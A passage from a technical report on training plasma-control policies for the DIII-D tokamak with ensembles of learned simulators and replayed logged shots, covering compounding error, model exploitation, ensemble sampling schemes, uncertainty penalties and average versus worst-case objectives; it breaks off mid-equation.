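# Training control policies on ensembles of learned simulators and replayed historical runs, and what this shows about robustness on the real system

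## Background: learning a controller from logged runs

A controller is a rule, such as a thermostat's, that turns a machine's measurements into commands. Engineers usually derive controllers from equations that describe the machine, or tune them on the machine itself. Sometimes they can do neither, because no equations are both fast and accurate enough and each trial on the machine costs too much or risks damage. Such a machine may still have decades of logged runs. Engineers can fit neural networks to those logs so that each network simulates the machine, and then train a controller by trial and error in the simulations. They fit several networks instead of one, in the hope that a controller that works on all of them will also work on the machine.

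### A tokamak and its controller

The best-documented cases come from nuclear fusion. A tokamak is a ring-shaped vessel that uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma, a gas so hot that electrons have separated from their nuclei. Some of the nuclei fuse and release energy. Physicists run a tokamak in short pulses called shots. On DIII-D, a tokamak that General Atomics operates in San Diego, a typical shot lasts six to eight seconds, with about a second of ramp-up, a "flat top" of several seconds in which conditions hold steady, and a second of ramp-down (Char, Chung and colleagues, 2024, *Full Shot Predictions for the DIII-D Tokamak via Deep Recurrent Networks*). DIII-D has run more than 100,000 shots since 1986.

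Sonker, Farre Kaga and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks*, wanted to control how fast the DIII-D plasma spins at each distance from its centre, because rotation affects stability. Their problem illustrates the basic terms. The *state* is the condition of the machine at one moment, which they describe with 25 numbers for quantities such as temperature, density, pressure and rotation. An *action* is one set of commands. Here it sets the power and torque of the beams that fire fast atoms into the plasma, the voltage on a gas valve, and the power of a microwave heater. The controller can change these four settings every 20 milliseconds. The *policy* is the function that turns measurements into an action. Theirs is a neural network that takes 20 numbers as input, including the present settings, an estimate of the present rotation and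 the operators' target rotation.

The *reward* is a score for each time step. Sonker and colleagues squared the gap between the target and actual rotation at 33 points from the core to the edge, added up the results, and made the total negative, so a perfect match scores zero and anything else scores less. An *episode*, or rollout, is one simulated run from start to end. Each of their logged shots holds about four seconds of data, or about 200 actions.

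Reinforcement learning is a family of methods that improve a policy by trying it out, recording the rewards and adjusting the policy towards whatever scored better. The quantity to maximise is the expected total reward,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\Big],$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less.

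### Why the log has to be enough

Training a tokamak controller by trial and error on the real device is not feasible. In *Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Tokamak Control*, Char, Abbate and colleagues (2023) call each shot extremely expensive and note that methods that learn without a simulator usually need millions of samples. At 200 actions per shot, one million samples would take 5,000 shots, which is nearly two years of all DIII-D's shots at its average rate since 1986. The untrained policy's actions in the early shots would also be close to random.

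Physics simulators work for training some plasma controllers. Other teams have used them to train controllers for the plasma's shape, which follows well-understood laws. Temperature, density and rotation are harder to simulate. Different aspects of the plasma evolve at different speeds, so the best simulators compute them separately, and even then they need outside information such as the density at the plasma's edge. These simulators are slow and often still wrong, and Sonker and colleagues did not use them.

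Offline reinforcement learning (older papers call it batch reinforcement learning) means learning a policy from a fixed set of past records. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) specifies that the learner collects no data of its own and that the policy runs on the real system only after training has finished. The records come from human operators or older controllers, and this causes the central difficulty. A policy that improves on the old behaviour has to act differently from it, and the more differently it acts, the fewer records there are of what happens next. Levine and colleagues call this distributional shift.

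Some offline methods learn the policy directly from the records. The method in this report first fits a *learned simulator*, also called a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action.

### Compounding error

A learned simulator makes one-step predictions, while a shot takes hundreds of steps. To simulate a whole shot, engineers give the network the starting state, take its prediction, and use that prediction as the input for the next step:

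$$\hat{s}_{t+1} = f(\hat{s}_t, a_t).$$

After the first step the network works from its own output, mistakes included.

A short calculation gives the size of the problem. Suppose that each prediction made from a correct state is off by at most $\epsilon$, and that the network magnifies any error already in its input by a factor of at most $L$. If the error is $e_h$ after $h$ steps, then it is at most $L e_h + \epsilon$ one step later. Starting from zero error, this adds up to

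$$e_h \le \epsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{h-1}).$$

The error a learned simulator can accumulate over a run depends on the network's Lipschitz constant $L$, which measures how steeply its output can change with its input. With a one-step error $\epsilon$ of 0.01 over 200 steps, the accumulated error never exceeds 0.1 if $L = 0.9$, because each step shrinks earlier errors. It can reach 2 if $L = 1$ and about 26, or 2,600 times the one-step error, if $L = 1.02$. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) proves a bound of this kind for simulators whose predictions are random.

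These are worst cases. Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, directly measured how prediction error grows, using a small artificial system whose stability they could adjust. When the system was stable, the error climbed and then levelled off, though by their account this mostly happened after the predictions were already useless for control. As they moved the system towards instability, the predictions degraded quickly, and once it was unstable the error grew too fast to plot. Random disturbances raised the error without making it diverge faster, and adding state variables made little difference as long as the stability stayed the same. The system's behaviour affected the error more than the network's design did.

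Tokamak plasmas in their steady phase seem relatively easy to simulate. Char and colleagues reported in 2023 that their simulator was often accurate for entire shots, whereas earlier offline methods had used theirs for only one to five steps at a time. In rare cases the error still exploded, so they clamped the predicted state to the range of most of the historical data, which keeps the predictions bounded but does not make them accurate.

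### Model exploitation

Studies of compounding error usually replay a recorded list of commands and compare the predicted run with the logged one. This is an *open-loop* test because the commands are fixed in advance. A policy runs in *closed loop*, so its commands depend on what has just happened, and training changes it in whatever way raises its score in the simulator. If the simulator wrongly predicts that an odd combination of settings works well, training will tend to find that combination. The policy then scores well by using the simulator's errors but fails on the real system, which is called *model exploitation*.

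Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, explain why the usual precautions against overfitting do not help. Checking a network's predictions on held-out data shows how accurate they are only on states like those in the data. Policy training moves away from those states and, in their words, "exactly towards areas where data is scarce and the model is inaccurate".

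A recent example comes from a computer game, where a policy can be tested on the real system often enough to show the failure as it happens. In *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, Kieto (2026) trained a policy to control a team of five heroes inside a learned simulator of the game and played 60 real games after every update. In two runs the policy climbed to about 30 wins, then collapsed to eight or fewer within four to six updates, and such collapses recurred. Nothing Kieto measured inside the simulator tracked them. Simulated reward had a correlation of only 0.23 with real wins, compared with 0.84 for kills in the real games. The simulator rewarded safe play too much, so the policy was learning to stop fighting. Kieto stopped the collapses by retraining the simulator on the policy's latest real games and keeping the policy close to the version that had done best in real play. The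 project used about 46,000 real games, far more runs than a tokamak could provide. Kieto used a single simulator, so the episode shows the problem but does not test whether ensembles solve it, which is the subject of most of the later evidence.

Could a sufficiently good simulator avoid the problem? Bhamidipaty and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, give a formal answer. Write $J_T(\pi)$ for a policy's expected total reward under the real dynamics $T$, and $J_{\hat T}(\pi)$ for the same under the simulator's. The simulator is exploitable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

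$$J_T(\pi) > J_T(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\hat T}(\pi') > J_{\hat T}(\pi),$$

in other words, if it ranks some pair of policies the wrong way round. They prove that when the policies can vary continuously, every simulator is exploitable unless it ranks all policies exactly as reality does or one of the two gives every policy the same score. Restricting attention to nearly optimal policies does not help.

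The theorem guarantees that some pair of policies is misranked, but the two may differ very little, and it does not show that training will find them. It also covers only systems with finitely many states and actions. The same paper gives a formula for how large the misranking can get. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ is 100 steps (so the best possible total is 100), and the simulator's next-step probabilities are wrong by at most one percentage point, the formula allows one policy to be better than another by almost 50 on the real system and worse by almost 50 in the simulator. With an error of a tenth of a point, the margin falls to about 9. Most simulators will do better than this worst case, but small one-step errors do not rule out large mistakes about which policy is better.

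### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

A simulator's predictions can be uncertain for two reasons. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from a lack of data, so more data would reduce it. *Aleatoric* uncertainty is randomness in the system itself, which more data of the same kind would not remove. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) gives the example of a roulette wheel. A newcomer does not know whether the wheel is biased and could find out by watching a few thousand spins, but she still could not predict the next one.

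The line between them depends on what one measures. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which counts as pure chance until someone knows the coin's exact physical state, and then becomes partly predictable. Likewise, if something affects a plasma and no sensor records it, the simulator will model its effect as chance.

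An *ensemble* is a set of learned simulators, called *members*, fitted to the same log from different random starts or resamples. Sonker and colleagues have each member predict a spread of next states to represent the aleatoric part of the uncertainty, and they estimate the epistemic part from the disagreement between members. This is standard practice, but it gives only an estimate. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue that the two terms have come to cover several different quantities, and that a popular measure closely related to ensemble disagreement can be a highly inaccurate guide to how much uncertainty further data would remove. Disagreement can also miss errors that all members share, because they learn from the same records, usually with the same design.

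### History

Bhamidipaty and colleagues trace the worry about policies that exploit a model's errors back to control research of the 1990s. In 2011 Deisenroth and Rasmussen published PILCO, which learned control from very little data using Gaussian processes, statistical models that give a margin of error with each prediction. Gaussian processes scale badly to large problems. In 2018 Kurutach and colleagues replaced them with an ensemble of neural networks. On simulated robot tasks, their method used about a hundredth of the data needed by the best methods without a learned simulator and performed as well. Chua and colleagues published PETS, another influential ensemble method, the same year. Meanwhile roboticists had been developing *domain randomization*, which varies a simulator's parameters during training so that the policy must work across all the variations; Tobin and colleagues' 2017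 paper is the usual reference. Char and colleagues cited both PETS and domain randomization as reasons to train their tokamak controller on many possible versions of the machine.

### The question

Suppose a policy does well in every learned simulator in an ensemble, in episodes that replay the starting states and settings of many *historical runs*, which are logged runs of the real machine. What does this show about its behaviour on the real system?

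Success across ensemble members and replayed runs shows that a controller tolerates the differences between those members and between those runs. For this robustness to carry over to the real machine, the set also needs *coverage*, meaning that something in it comes close to what the machine will actually do. Sonker and colleagues explicitly assume that the true dynamics lie within the range their 25 members span. More simulation in the same members cannot test this assumption. There is also reason to doubt it in their case, because their log covers more than a decade of upgrades to DIII-D, during which the machine's response to the same commands drifted. The next shot will take place on the machine as it is now.

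Even when an ensemble covers the real system's dynamics, the *sim-to-real gap*, the difference between a policy's behaviour in simulation and on the real system, can come from parts that the ensemble does not vary. Sonker and colleagues fitted all 25 of their simulators to smooth rotation profiles that software reconstructs after a shot, but during a shot the policy has to rely on a faster and much noisier estimate. To compensate, they added random noise to the policy's inputs during training, and chose the amount by raising it until performance in the simulator began to suffer.

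## How the training procedure works, step by step

Sonker and colleagues trained their DIII-D rotation controller in two phases. They fitted the learned simulators to the log once, and then ran a loop that simulates episodes and improves the policy after each batch of them. In outline:

1. Fit 25 learned simulators, the members of the ensemble, to about 18,000 logged shots.
2. Pick a logged shot. It supplies the starting state and the commands that the policy does not control.
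3. Pick another shot from the same experimental session and build the target rotation from it.
4. Pick one member at random and keep it for the whole episode.
5. Simulate the shot. Every 20 milliseconds the policy turns its inputs, with a little random noise added, into four settings; the member predicts the next state; and the reward formula scores the result.
6. After a batch of episodes, change the policy so that actions which turned out better than expected become more likely. Return to step 2.

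The loop maximises the policy's average score over members, runs and targets:

$$\bar J(\pi) = \frac{1}{25}\sum_{i=1}^{25} \mathbb{E}_{\text{run, target}}\big[J(\pi;\ \text{member } i,\ \text{run},\ \text{target})\big].$$

Averaging scores across the ensemble can hide a failure in one member. A policy that scores −10 in 24 members and −100 in the last one averages −13.6, so training will select it over a policy that scores −15 in all 25.

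### Fitting the members

Each member of the ensemble takes the 25 numbers that describe the plasma and 12 for the commands. Five of the 25 are single quantities such as the stored energy. The other 20 summarise six profiles, which are curves from the plasma's centre to its edge. Principal component analysis, a standard way to compress measurements that vary together, reduces the 33 points of the rotation curve to four numbers while keeping more than 99% of the variation.

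The network also has a recurrent layer, which carries information from one time step to the next. Twenty-five numbers do not describe a plasma completely, and its recent past can help fill in the rest. When Char and colleagues compared designs for their 2024 simulator, a network without memory had a 20% larger squared one-step error than one with memory.

For every state number a member predicts a mean and a variance, and the simulation draws the next value at random from the bell curve that the two define. If the true next value is $s'$, the usual loss for fitting a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$ is

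$$\ell = \frac{(\mu - s')^2}{\sigma^2} + \log \sigma^2.$$

The first term becomes large when the mean is wrong and the variance is too small, while the second term grows with the variance, so the loss is lowest when the variance equals the average squared error. Sonker and colleagues first trained the network to predict the means using plain squared error, then used this loss to train only the part that outputs the variance. They report that this explained more of the variation in the data. One likely reason is that the first term divides each error by the variance, so a network that learns both at once can lower its loss on difficult cases by raising the variance instead of improving the mean.

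The members differ because each learns from a different resample of the log, a technique called *bootstrapping*. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018), the paper that introduced PETS, describes the usual method, which is to draw $N$ records at random from a log of $N$, putting each one back before the next draw. Some records then appear several times, and any given record is missing from a resample with probability $(1 - 1/N)^N$, or about 37%. The members agree where the log holds many similar records, because losing a third of them changes little, and disagree where it holds few, because each member's prediction then depends on which of them it received.

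Bootstrapping is poorly suited to the drift in DIII-D's behaviour over the years of the log, and Sonker and colleagues acknowledge that their ensemble members capture this drift only in part. A rough calculation suggests why. If the newest tenth of the log, 1,800 shots, reflects the current machine and each resample consists of whole shots, the number of new shots in a resample averages 1,800 with a standard deviation of about 40. Nearly every member therefore trains on data that is between 9.5% and 10.5% new, so all 25 describe roughly the same blend of the old and current machines rather than the current machine alone.

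### Drawing the run, the commands and the target

Each episode starts from a state that the real plasma reached in a logged shot. For the pressure and rotation controller they described in 2023, Char and colleagues drew starting states from the first 500 milliseconds of the flat top, across all logged shots. The policy therefore meets the conditions of later parts of a shot only after many simulated steps, when errors have had time to build up. To avoid this, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, start their simulated runs from any moment of any logged run. They also give the policy the history up to that moment, which it needs to initialize its memory.

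The logged shot also supplies the commands that the policy doesn't set. In the rotation study, the policy sets only four of the 12 command inputs. The other eight are the toroidal magnetic field, the target plasma current, and six numbers for the plasma's shape and position. Char and colleagues' controller set only beam power and torque, and they state that every other command repeats what happened in the shot that supplied the starting state.

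Replaying these inputs unchanged assumes that the policy's actions would not have affected them. For the shape numbers this is an idealisation, because they result from other feedback controllers working on the same plasma. In simulation the plasma keeps its logged shape however the policy heats it. Char and colleagues state that they assume the existing controllers can set the shape exactly.

Pairing 18,000 replayed shots with 25 ensemble members gives 450,000 possible combinations, not counting the choice of target. The starting states and settings all occurred on the machine, but the dynamics come from only 25 models fitted to a single log.

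Each episode also needs a target. In 2023 Char and colleagues drew targets uniformly from fixed ranges, regardless of the shot being replayed, so a policy could face a pressure target that the plasma in that episode could not reach. A policy given an impossible target scores poorly whatever it does, and may learn to push the machine's settings to their limits. Sonker and colleagues instead pick a second shot from the same session as the replayed one, take its rotation profile at two moments, and make the target jump from one profile to the other. Shots in a session tend to be similar, so a profile reached in one should be reachable in another.

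That is not a guarantee, because the second shot's rotation may have depended on a setting that the policy does not control. It also limits training to profiles that operators have already produced, so the policy gets no practice at reaching new ones, even though new profiles may be the reason for wanting a better controller.

### Updating the policy with PPO

Sonker and colleagues, like Char and colleagues before them, improve the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that Schulman and colleagues published in 2017. During training, the policy outputs a probability distribution over actions and samples an action from it, so it tries slightly different settings in similar situations and the algorithm can compare the results.

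To judge an action, PPO trains another network, the value network, to estimate the total reward that the current policy can expect from a given situation. The *advantage* $A_t$ of an action is the reward that followed it minus what the value network expected. PPO then changes the policy to make actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative one less likely. Because the advantages describe the old policy, they become misleading if the policy changes a lot at once. PPO handles this by maximising

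$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)\Big],$$

where $\rho_t$ is the probability of the action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and the clip function cuts off values outside the range given. Char and colleagues used $\varepsilon = 0.25$. Making a good action more than 25% likelier than before therefore brings no further gain in that update. The algorithm next discards the batch, simulates new episodes with the updated policy and repeats.

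The clip limits each update but not their combined effect. After 20 updates in the same direction, an action could be $1.25^{20}$, or about 87, times as likely as at the start. PPO also doesn't keep the policy close to the operators' logged actions, so training will exploit a simulator's errors as readily as it finds real improvements, including in conditions the log doesn't cover. Protection against this model exploitation has to come from the ensemble, the replayed runs or an addition to the reward.

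### Noise on the policy's inputs

Sonker and colleagues add random noise with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1 to the policy's inputs. They set its size by how much noise the policy could tolerate in simulation, not by how far the real-time rotation estimate departs from the smooth profiles in the log. They do not report measuring that difference on past shots, which would have let them match the noise to it.

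Zero-mean noise also represents only part of the difference. If the real-time estimate is 5% low near the centre for a whole shot, the error does not average out, and a policy that has only learned to ignore jitter has not been trained to handle it. How an ensemble should be sampled also depends on whether errors cancel over time or persist.

### One member per episode, one per step, or the average

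Step 4 draws one ensemble member and keeps it for the whole episode, which is called *per-episode sampling*. An engineer could instead draw a new member at every time step (*per-step sampling*) or average all members' predictions at each step. The three options use the same members, with the same one-step errors, but produce very different simulations.

Suppose an ensemble with three members predicts a quantity that accumulates, like the water level in a tank, under commands fixed in advance. One member overestimates the change in level by 1 unit at every step, another predicts it exactly, and the third underestimates it by 1.

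With per-episode sampling, the predicted level after 100 steps is 100 units too high, correct, or 100 units too low, each with probability one third. The standard deviation is $100\sqrt{2/3}$, or about 82. With per-step sampling, the errors are independent and mostly cancel. Their variances add, so the standard deviation is $\sqrt{100}\sqrt{2/3}$, or about 8. With averaging, the errors of +1, 0 and −1 cancel at every step, so the standard deviation is zero.

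| Steps | Per-episode sampling | Per-step sampling | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 10 | 8.2 | 2.6 | 0 |
| 100 | 82 | 8.2 | 0 |
| 200 | 163 | 11.5 | 0 |

The per-episode and per-step columns are identical after one step, so a test of one-step predictions cannot distinguish the two sampling methods. Over 100 steps, per-episode sampling uses the same biased member throughout in a third of its episodes. Per-step sampling would have to draw that member 100 times in a row to do the same, and the odds against that are about $5 \times 10^{47}$ to one.

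Persistent errors matter for transfer because the policy will control only one real machine. If that machine responds more weakly to the beams than the members predict on average, it will keep doing so for the rest of the shot. Chua and colleagues say they keep one member throughout because they assume the true dynamics, though unknown, do not change over time. Ni and colleagues also fix the member for each simulated run, because they treat the ensemble as a set of guesses about the one system the policy will face.

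Feedback shrinks these errors but does not remove the difference between them. Suppose the tank now has a controller that removes a tenth of any excess at each step. If an ensemble member adds a constant error of +1 at each step, the level rises until it settles 10 units above the target, where the controller removes exactly 1 unit per step. If the error is instead a fresh draw of −1, 0 or +1 at each step, the level hovers around the target with a standard deviation of about 1.9. Training therefore pushes a policy to improve on this controller much more strongly under the constant error than under the random one.

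Control engineers' standard remedy for a lasting offset is the PID controller, which is more than a century old. As Char and Schneider (2023) describe in *PID-Inspired Inductive Biases for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Control Tasks*, it computes its command from the present error, the sum of past errors and the error's rate of change. The sum grows for as long as the offset lasts, strengthening the command until the offset is gone. In the per-step world this sum is useless, because past errors carry no information about the next one.

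The rotation policy of Sonker and colleagues does not take a sum of past errors as an input. Its 20 inputs are the four present settings plus four numbers each for the present rotation, the target, the target ten steps ahead and the present error. The policy could still build up a correction by adding a multiple of the error to its present setting at every step, since the setting would then contain a running sum of the errors. Training will favour that behaviour only if the simulated episodes contain lasting errors.

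Char and Schneider also tested the value of per-episode variation, using simulated masses attached to springs. They drew the masses, spring stiffnesses and damping at random for each episode and held them fixed throughout it. All five kinds of controller they compared did better on widely varying systems after training on such systems than after training on a single one. On the simpler system, a policy with a recurrent memory went from the worst score to the best. However, the training and test systems came from the same range, so the training was certain to cover the test conditions, which may not be true in a real deployment.

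Researchers who predict with Gaussian processes, the statistical models that PILCO used, found the same problem in their own field. Hewing, Arcari and colleagues (2019), in *On Simulation and Trajectory Prediction with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, simulated the system

$$x_{k+1} = 0.95\,x_k + \theta + w_k,$$

where $w_k$ is fresh noise and $\theta$ is an unknown offset. In one version they drew $\theta$ once per run, and in the other at every step. Over 20,000 runs, redrawing it gave a much smaller spread. The sizes follow from the equation. A constant offset eventually shifts $x$ by $\theta/(1-0.95)$, or 20 times $\theta$, whereas offsets redrawn at every step produce a spread of only about 3.2 times their own standard deviation. This system forgets 5% of its state at each step, so the gap stops growing, but it remains sixfold.

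Common prediction methods had treated the model's error at each step as independent, which amounts to per-step sampling. Ridderbusch, Ober-Blöbaum and Goulart (2022) call that assumption incorrect in *The Past Does Matter*. According to the 2025 review *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control*, it can severely degrade the estimated uncertainty along a predicted run.

Two findings from a 2024 study of DIII-D by Char and colleagues seem to point the other way. They predicted whole shots with an ensemble of four recurrent networks and counted how often the real measurements fell inside the predicted 90% ranges. Per-step sampling was more accurate and better calibrated than per-episode sampling. Far into a shot, the predicted ranges were too wide, which suggests that lasting differences between the networks exaggerated the typical error.

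That result concerns forecasts of shots whose commands were already on record. Forecast ranges should match the errors of an average shot, so ranges that are too wide count against the method. In policy training, too wide a spread loses some performance because the policy learns to handle machines that do not exist, while too narrow a spread leaves it unprepared for the real machine. The study also covered only commands that operators chose, and a trained policy will choose others.

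Chua and colleagues tried several sampling schemes on simulated robots and saw only minor differences between them. But their method, PETS, plans as it runs instead of training a policy in long simulated episodes. At every step it plans a short sequence of actions from the latest measured state, carries out the first action and plans again. Each new measurement removes the accumulated error, so a lasting bias has little time to affect the results.

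Sonker and colleagues tested finished policies in a simulator that averages the ensemble's predictions, which they found was the most accurate way to reproduce logged shots. At each step, the simulator draws one prediction from each of the 25 members and takes the mean. This removes the disagreement between members and most of the randomness, since the mean of 25 independent draws has a fifth of the noise of one draw. The test simulator therefore varies less than any simulator the policy trained in. A good test score shows that the policy works if the mean prediction is right, but not whether it still works if that prediction is wrong.

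In 2023 Char and colleagues used a stricter check to choose between candidate policies. They tested the candidates on a separate set of simulators, trained on recent shots that were not in the training simulators' data, and on replays of historical shots that they had held back from policy training.

### Continuous families and mixed designs

An ensemble of 25 members gives only 25 versions of the machine. In 2023, Char and colleagues obtained an unlimited number by training networks in groups of five, so that any weighted average of the five networks' parameters is also a working simulator. These averages form a simplex, a geometric region with the five networks at its corners. An added loss term pushed the corners apart to keep the region from shrinking to a point. They trained five such regions and drew a new simulator from them whenever they needed one.

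They chose this method because earlier work found it better calibrated than an ordinary ensemble. Their simulators were still overconfident on the most recent tenth of the shots. The average gap between the stated probability of a range and the share of measurements that fell inside it was 0.26 for pressure and about 0.30 over all outputs, where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is the worst possible. They attribute part of this to real differences between the newest shots and the older ones. Drawing more simulators from the same region does not help if the machine now operates outside it.

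Mixing designs is meant to reduce the errors that members share because they have the same inputs and structure. For one experiment, Char and colleagues added five regions of networks that also received earlier commands as input, and five whose inputs and outputs were limited to the quantities relevant to the task, bringing the total to 15 regions built from 75 networks. They had noticed that the most accurate design varied from shot to shot and hoped that using all of them would be safest. They used this larger mixture to choose fixed commands in advance, not to train the feedback policy.

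### Does the spread make a penalty unnecessary?

Many offline methods subtract an uncertainty penalty from the reward wherever the ensemble members disagree, so that the policy avoids those regions. Sonker and colleagues omit the penalty, arguing that simulated next states spread more widely in uncertain regions, so the policy "naturally receives fewer synthetic transitions in uncertain areas".

There is a good argument near this one. Their reward is a squared error, and for any uncertain quantity $x$ with target $x^*$,

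$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x - x^*)^2\big] = \big(\mathbb{E}[x] - x^*\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(x).$$

The squared error averaged over the ensemble equals the squared error of the members' mean prediction plus the variance of their predictions, so disagreement between members lowers a plan's score without a separate penalty. Suppose one plan leaves the rotation 5 units off target in every member, and another leaves it 10 units too high, exactly on target or 10 units too low, each in a third of the members. The average squared error is 25 for the first plan and about 67 for the second, so training will choose the first, even though the second plan's mean prediction is exactly on target.

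Char and colleagues saw signs of this effect in 2023. Their simulators' predictions were much more uncertain for differential rotation, the difference in rotation between two places in the plasma, than for pressure. When the two goals conflicted, the optimiser favoured pressure, which they attributed to this difference in uncertainty. The predictions also became more uncertain at low beam torque, and they suggest that this helped keep the policy away from that region.

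The claim about fewer transitions is weaker. Every simulated step produces one transition, wherever the policy is, so a policy that steers into an uncertain region in every episode will get most of its training data there. Because of the scatter, each state in that region turns up less often, and the policy gets less practice at it. Less practice makes the estimated advantages noisier, with errors as likely to be too high as too low, but it does not lower the reward.

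The squared error penalizes disagreement between ensemble members only on quantities in the reward, which here contains only rotation. If the members predict similar rotation for a combination of settings but very different densities, that combination receives no extra penalty. The effect also depends on the shape of the reward. If the aim were to make some output as large as possible, a plan that yields +30 in half the members and −10 in the others would average +10 and beat a plan that yields +5 in all of them.

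Most importantly, the simulators can agree and still be wrong, because they may share an error. The variance each one predicts may not reveal the error either. Chua and colleagues point out that this variance takes arbitrary values on inputs unlike the training data, so it may be small there. The clamping that Char and colleagues used in 2023 to contain runaway predictions can also hide disagreement, because two predictions that would have diverged far beyond the limit are both set to it.

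Char and colleagues omitted a penalty for more practical reasons. Tuning its size would have taken more trials on the real device than they could run, and earlier methods relied on penalties partly because their simulators were accurate for only a few steps. Ni and colleagues also omit the penalty, but they stop a simulated run as soon as the members disagree more than they do anywhere in the log. They still tuned two other settings for each dataset according to performance on the true system, which in their case was itself a simulation.

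A benchmark built on the same DIII-D ensemble gives some reason to think a penalty may help. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Plasma Control in Nuclear Fusion*, Bao, Sonker and colleagues (2026) used the averaged ensemble in place of the real machine, generated a log from it, and trained each method on that log. MOPO, which uses an uncertainty penalty, had a lower average error than PPO without one on all four tasks, by under 1% for density, 7% for rotation, 18% for pressure and 20% for temperature. In Sonker and colleagues' own simulated comparison, PPO had come first and MOPO near the bottom. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the penalty, because the two methods also differ in other ways. For example, MOPO in its original form runs its simulator for only one or five steps at a time.

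## What theory says about training on a set of learned simulators

Sonker and colleagues' training loop maximises the policy's average score over the members of the ensemble. An engineer could instead maximise its score in whichever member it does worst. If $J(\pi, m)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ in member $m$, and there are $N$ members, the two objectives are

$$\max_\pi \frac{1}{N}\sum_{m} J(\pi, m) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_\pi \min_{m} J(\pi, m).$$

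### Average score or worst score

The argument for choosing the policy with the best average score across the ensemble is Bayesian. It uses the log to assign each candidate system a probability of being the real machine. If the ensemble members are a fair sample of the candidates, a policy's average score over them estimates its expected score on the real machine. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) proves that a policy's expected score over the candidates equals its expected score on the real machine if the true system comes from the distribution the engineer assumed before seeing any data. Nobody can check that condition for an ensemble of neural networks, whose distribution results from random starting weights and resampling.

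Optimizing the score in the worst member gives a guarantee without any probabilities. If the real machine behaves exactly like one of the members, the real score cannot fall below the worst member's score. An average can hide a failure in one member, as in the earlier example of −10 and −100, but only up to a limit. A policy's *shortfall* in a member is the best possible score there minus the policy's own score. If the average shortfall over 25 members is 2, the shortfall in any one member is at most 50.

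The drawback of that guarantee is that one badly fitted member can determine the policy. If 24 networks predict that high beam power is safe and one wrongly predicts that it ruins the plasma, the worst-case policy may avoid high power altogether. Uncertainty penalties are a milder form of the same caution. Ni and colleagues derive them by letting an adversary change the system's next-state probabilities, with a penalty on the adversary that grows with the size of the change. To a first approximation, the adversary lowers the value of an action in proportion to the variance of what comes next. Practical methods use the ensemble's disagreement as a stand-in for that variance.

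For linear systems, where the next state is a weighted sum of the present state and command plus noise, theory gives some guidance on which objective to choose. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, prove that as data accumulate, averaging over a well-chosen distribution of systems approaches the best possible controller at the fastest achievable rate. Designing for the single best estimate, as if it were exact, achieves the same rate, so averaging has no rate advantage when data are plentiful. With little data, the worst-case design does better because it can stabilise the system even when the estimates are coarse.

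### Policies that work out which machine they face

Both objectives allow the policy to have a memory, and whether it has one can matter more than which objective is used. Ghosh and colleagues explain why with the *epistemic POMDP*. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a control problem in which the policy cannot see everything that matters. In the epistemic version, each episode draws one candidate system and keeps it to the end, and the policy isn't told which one. Sampling one simulator from an ensemble for each episode creates the same problem. Even if the sensors report the complete state, the policy can only infer which system it is controlling from how that system has responded so far in the episode, so the best policy uses that history.

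Ghosh and colleagues illustrate this with a guessing game. A policy guesses the label of a picture of clothing. After each wrong guess, it loses a point and guesses again on the same picture. A standard algorithm learned to always guess the most likely label, which is perfect on the training pictures. When it mislabeled a new picture, it repeated the wrong answer indefinitely. Suppose a picture has a 60% chance of being a shirt, 30% of being a coat and 10% of being a dress. Over 20 guesses, always answering "shirt" loses 8 points on average, while ruling out each wrong answer and guessing the next most likely label loses 0.5.

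Ni and colleagues illustrate the same idea in a setting closer to learning from logs, a two-armed bandit, which is a choice between two slot machines, or arms, with unknown odds. Arm 0 pays out half the time, and the log contains only plays of arm 0. After training on this log, the ensemble members make similar predictions for arm 0 but different ones for arm 1, where the estimated uncertainty is about ten times as high. A policy with a large enough uncertainty penalty always plays arm 0, whereas a policy that has a memory and maximises the average reward over members tries arm 1 for a while, then commits to whichever arm looks better.

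Suppose the second policy plays arm 1 ten times in an episode of 100 plays and then chooses correctly. If arm 1 pays 20% of the time, the policy earns 47 on average, against 50 for always playing arm 0. If arm 1 pays 80% of the time, the policy earns 80 on average, against 50. The worst-case objective would also stay with arm 0 if arm 1 paid less than half the time in any ensemble member, since exploring would earn slightly less in that member. Ni and colleagues prove that in some cases of this kind the averaging policy beats the worst-case policy by a definite margin. Their proof assumes that the true system is among the candidates.

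Memory can also decide whether control is possible at all. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization*, consider the system

$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + u_t,$$

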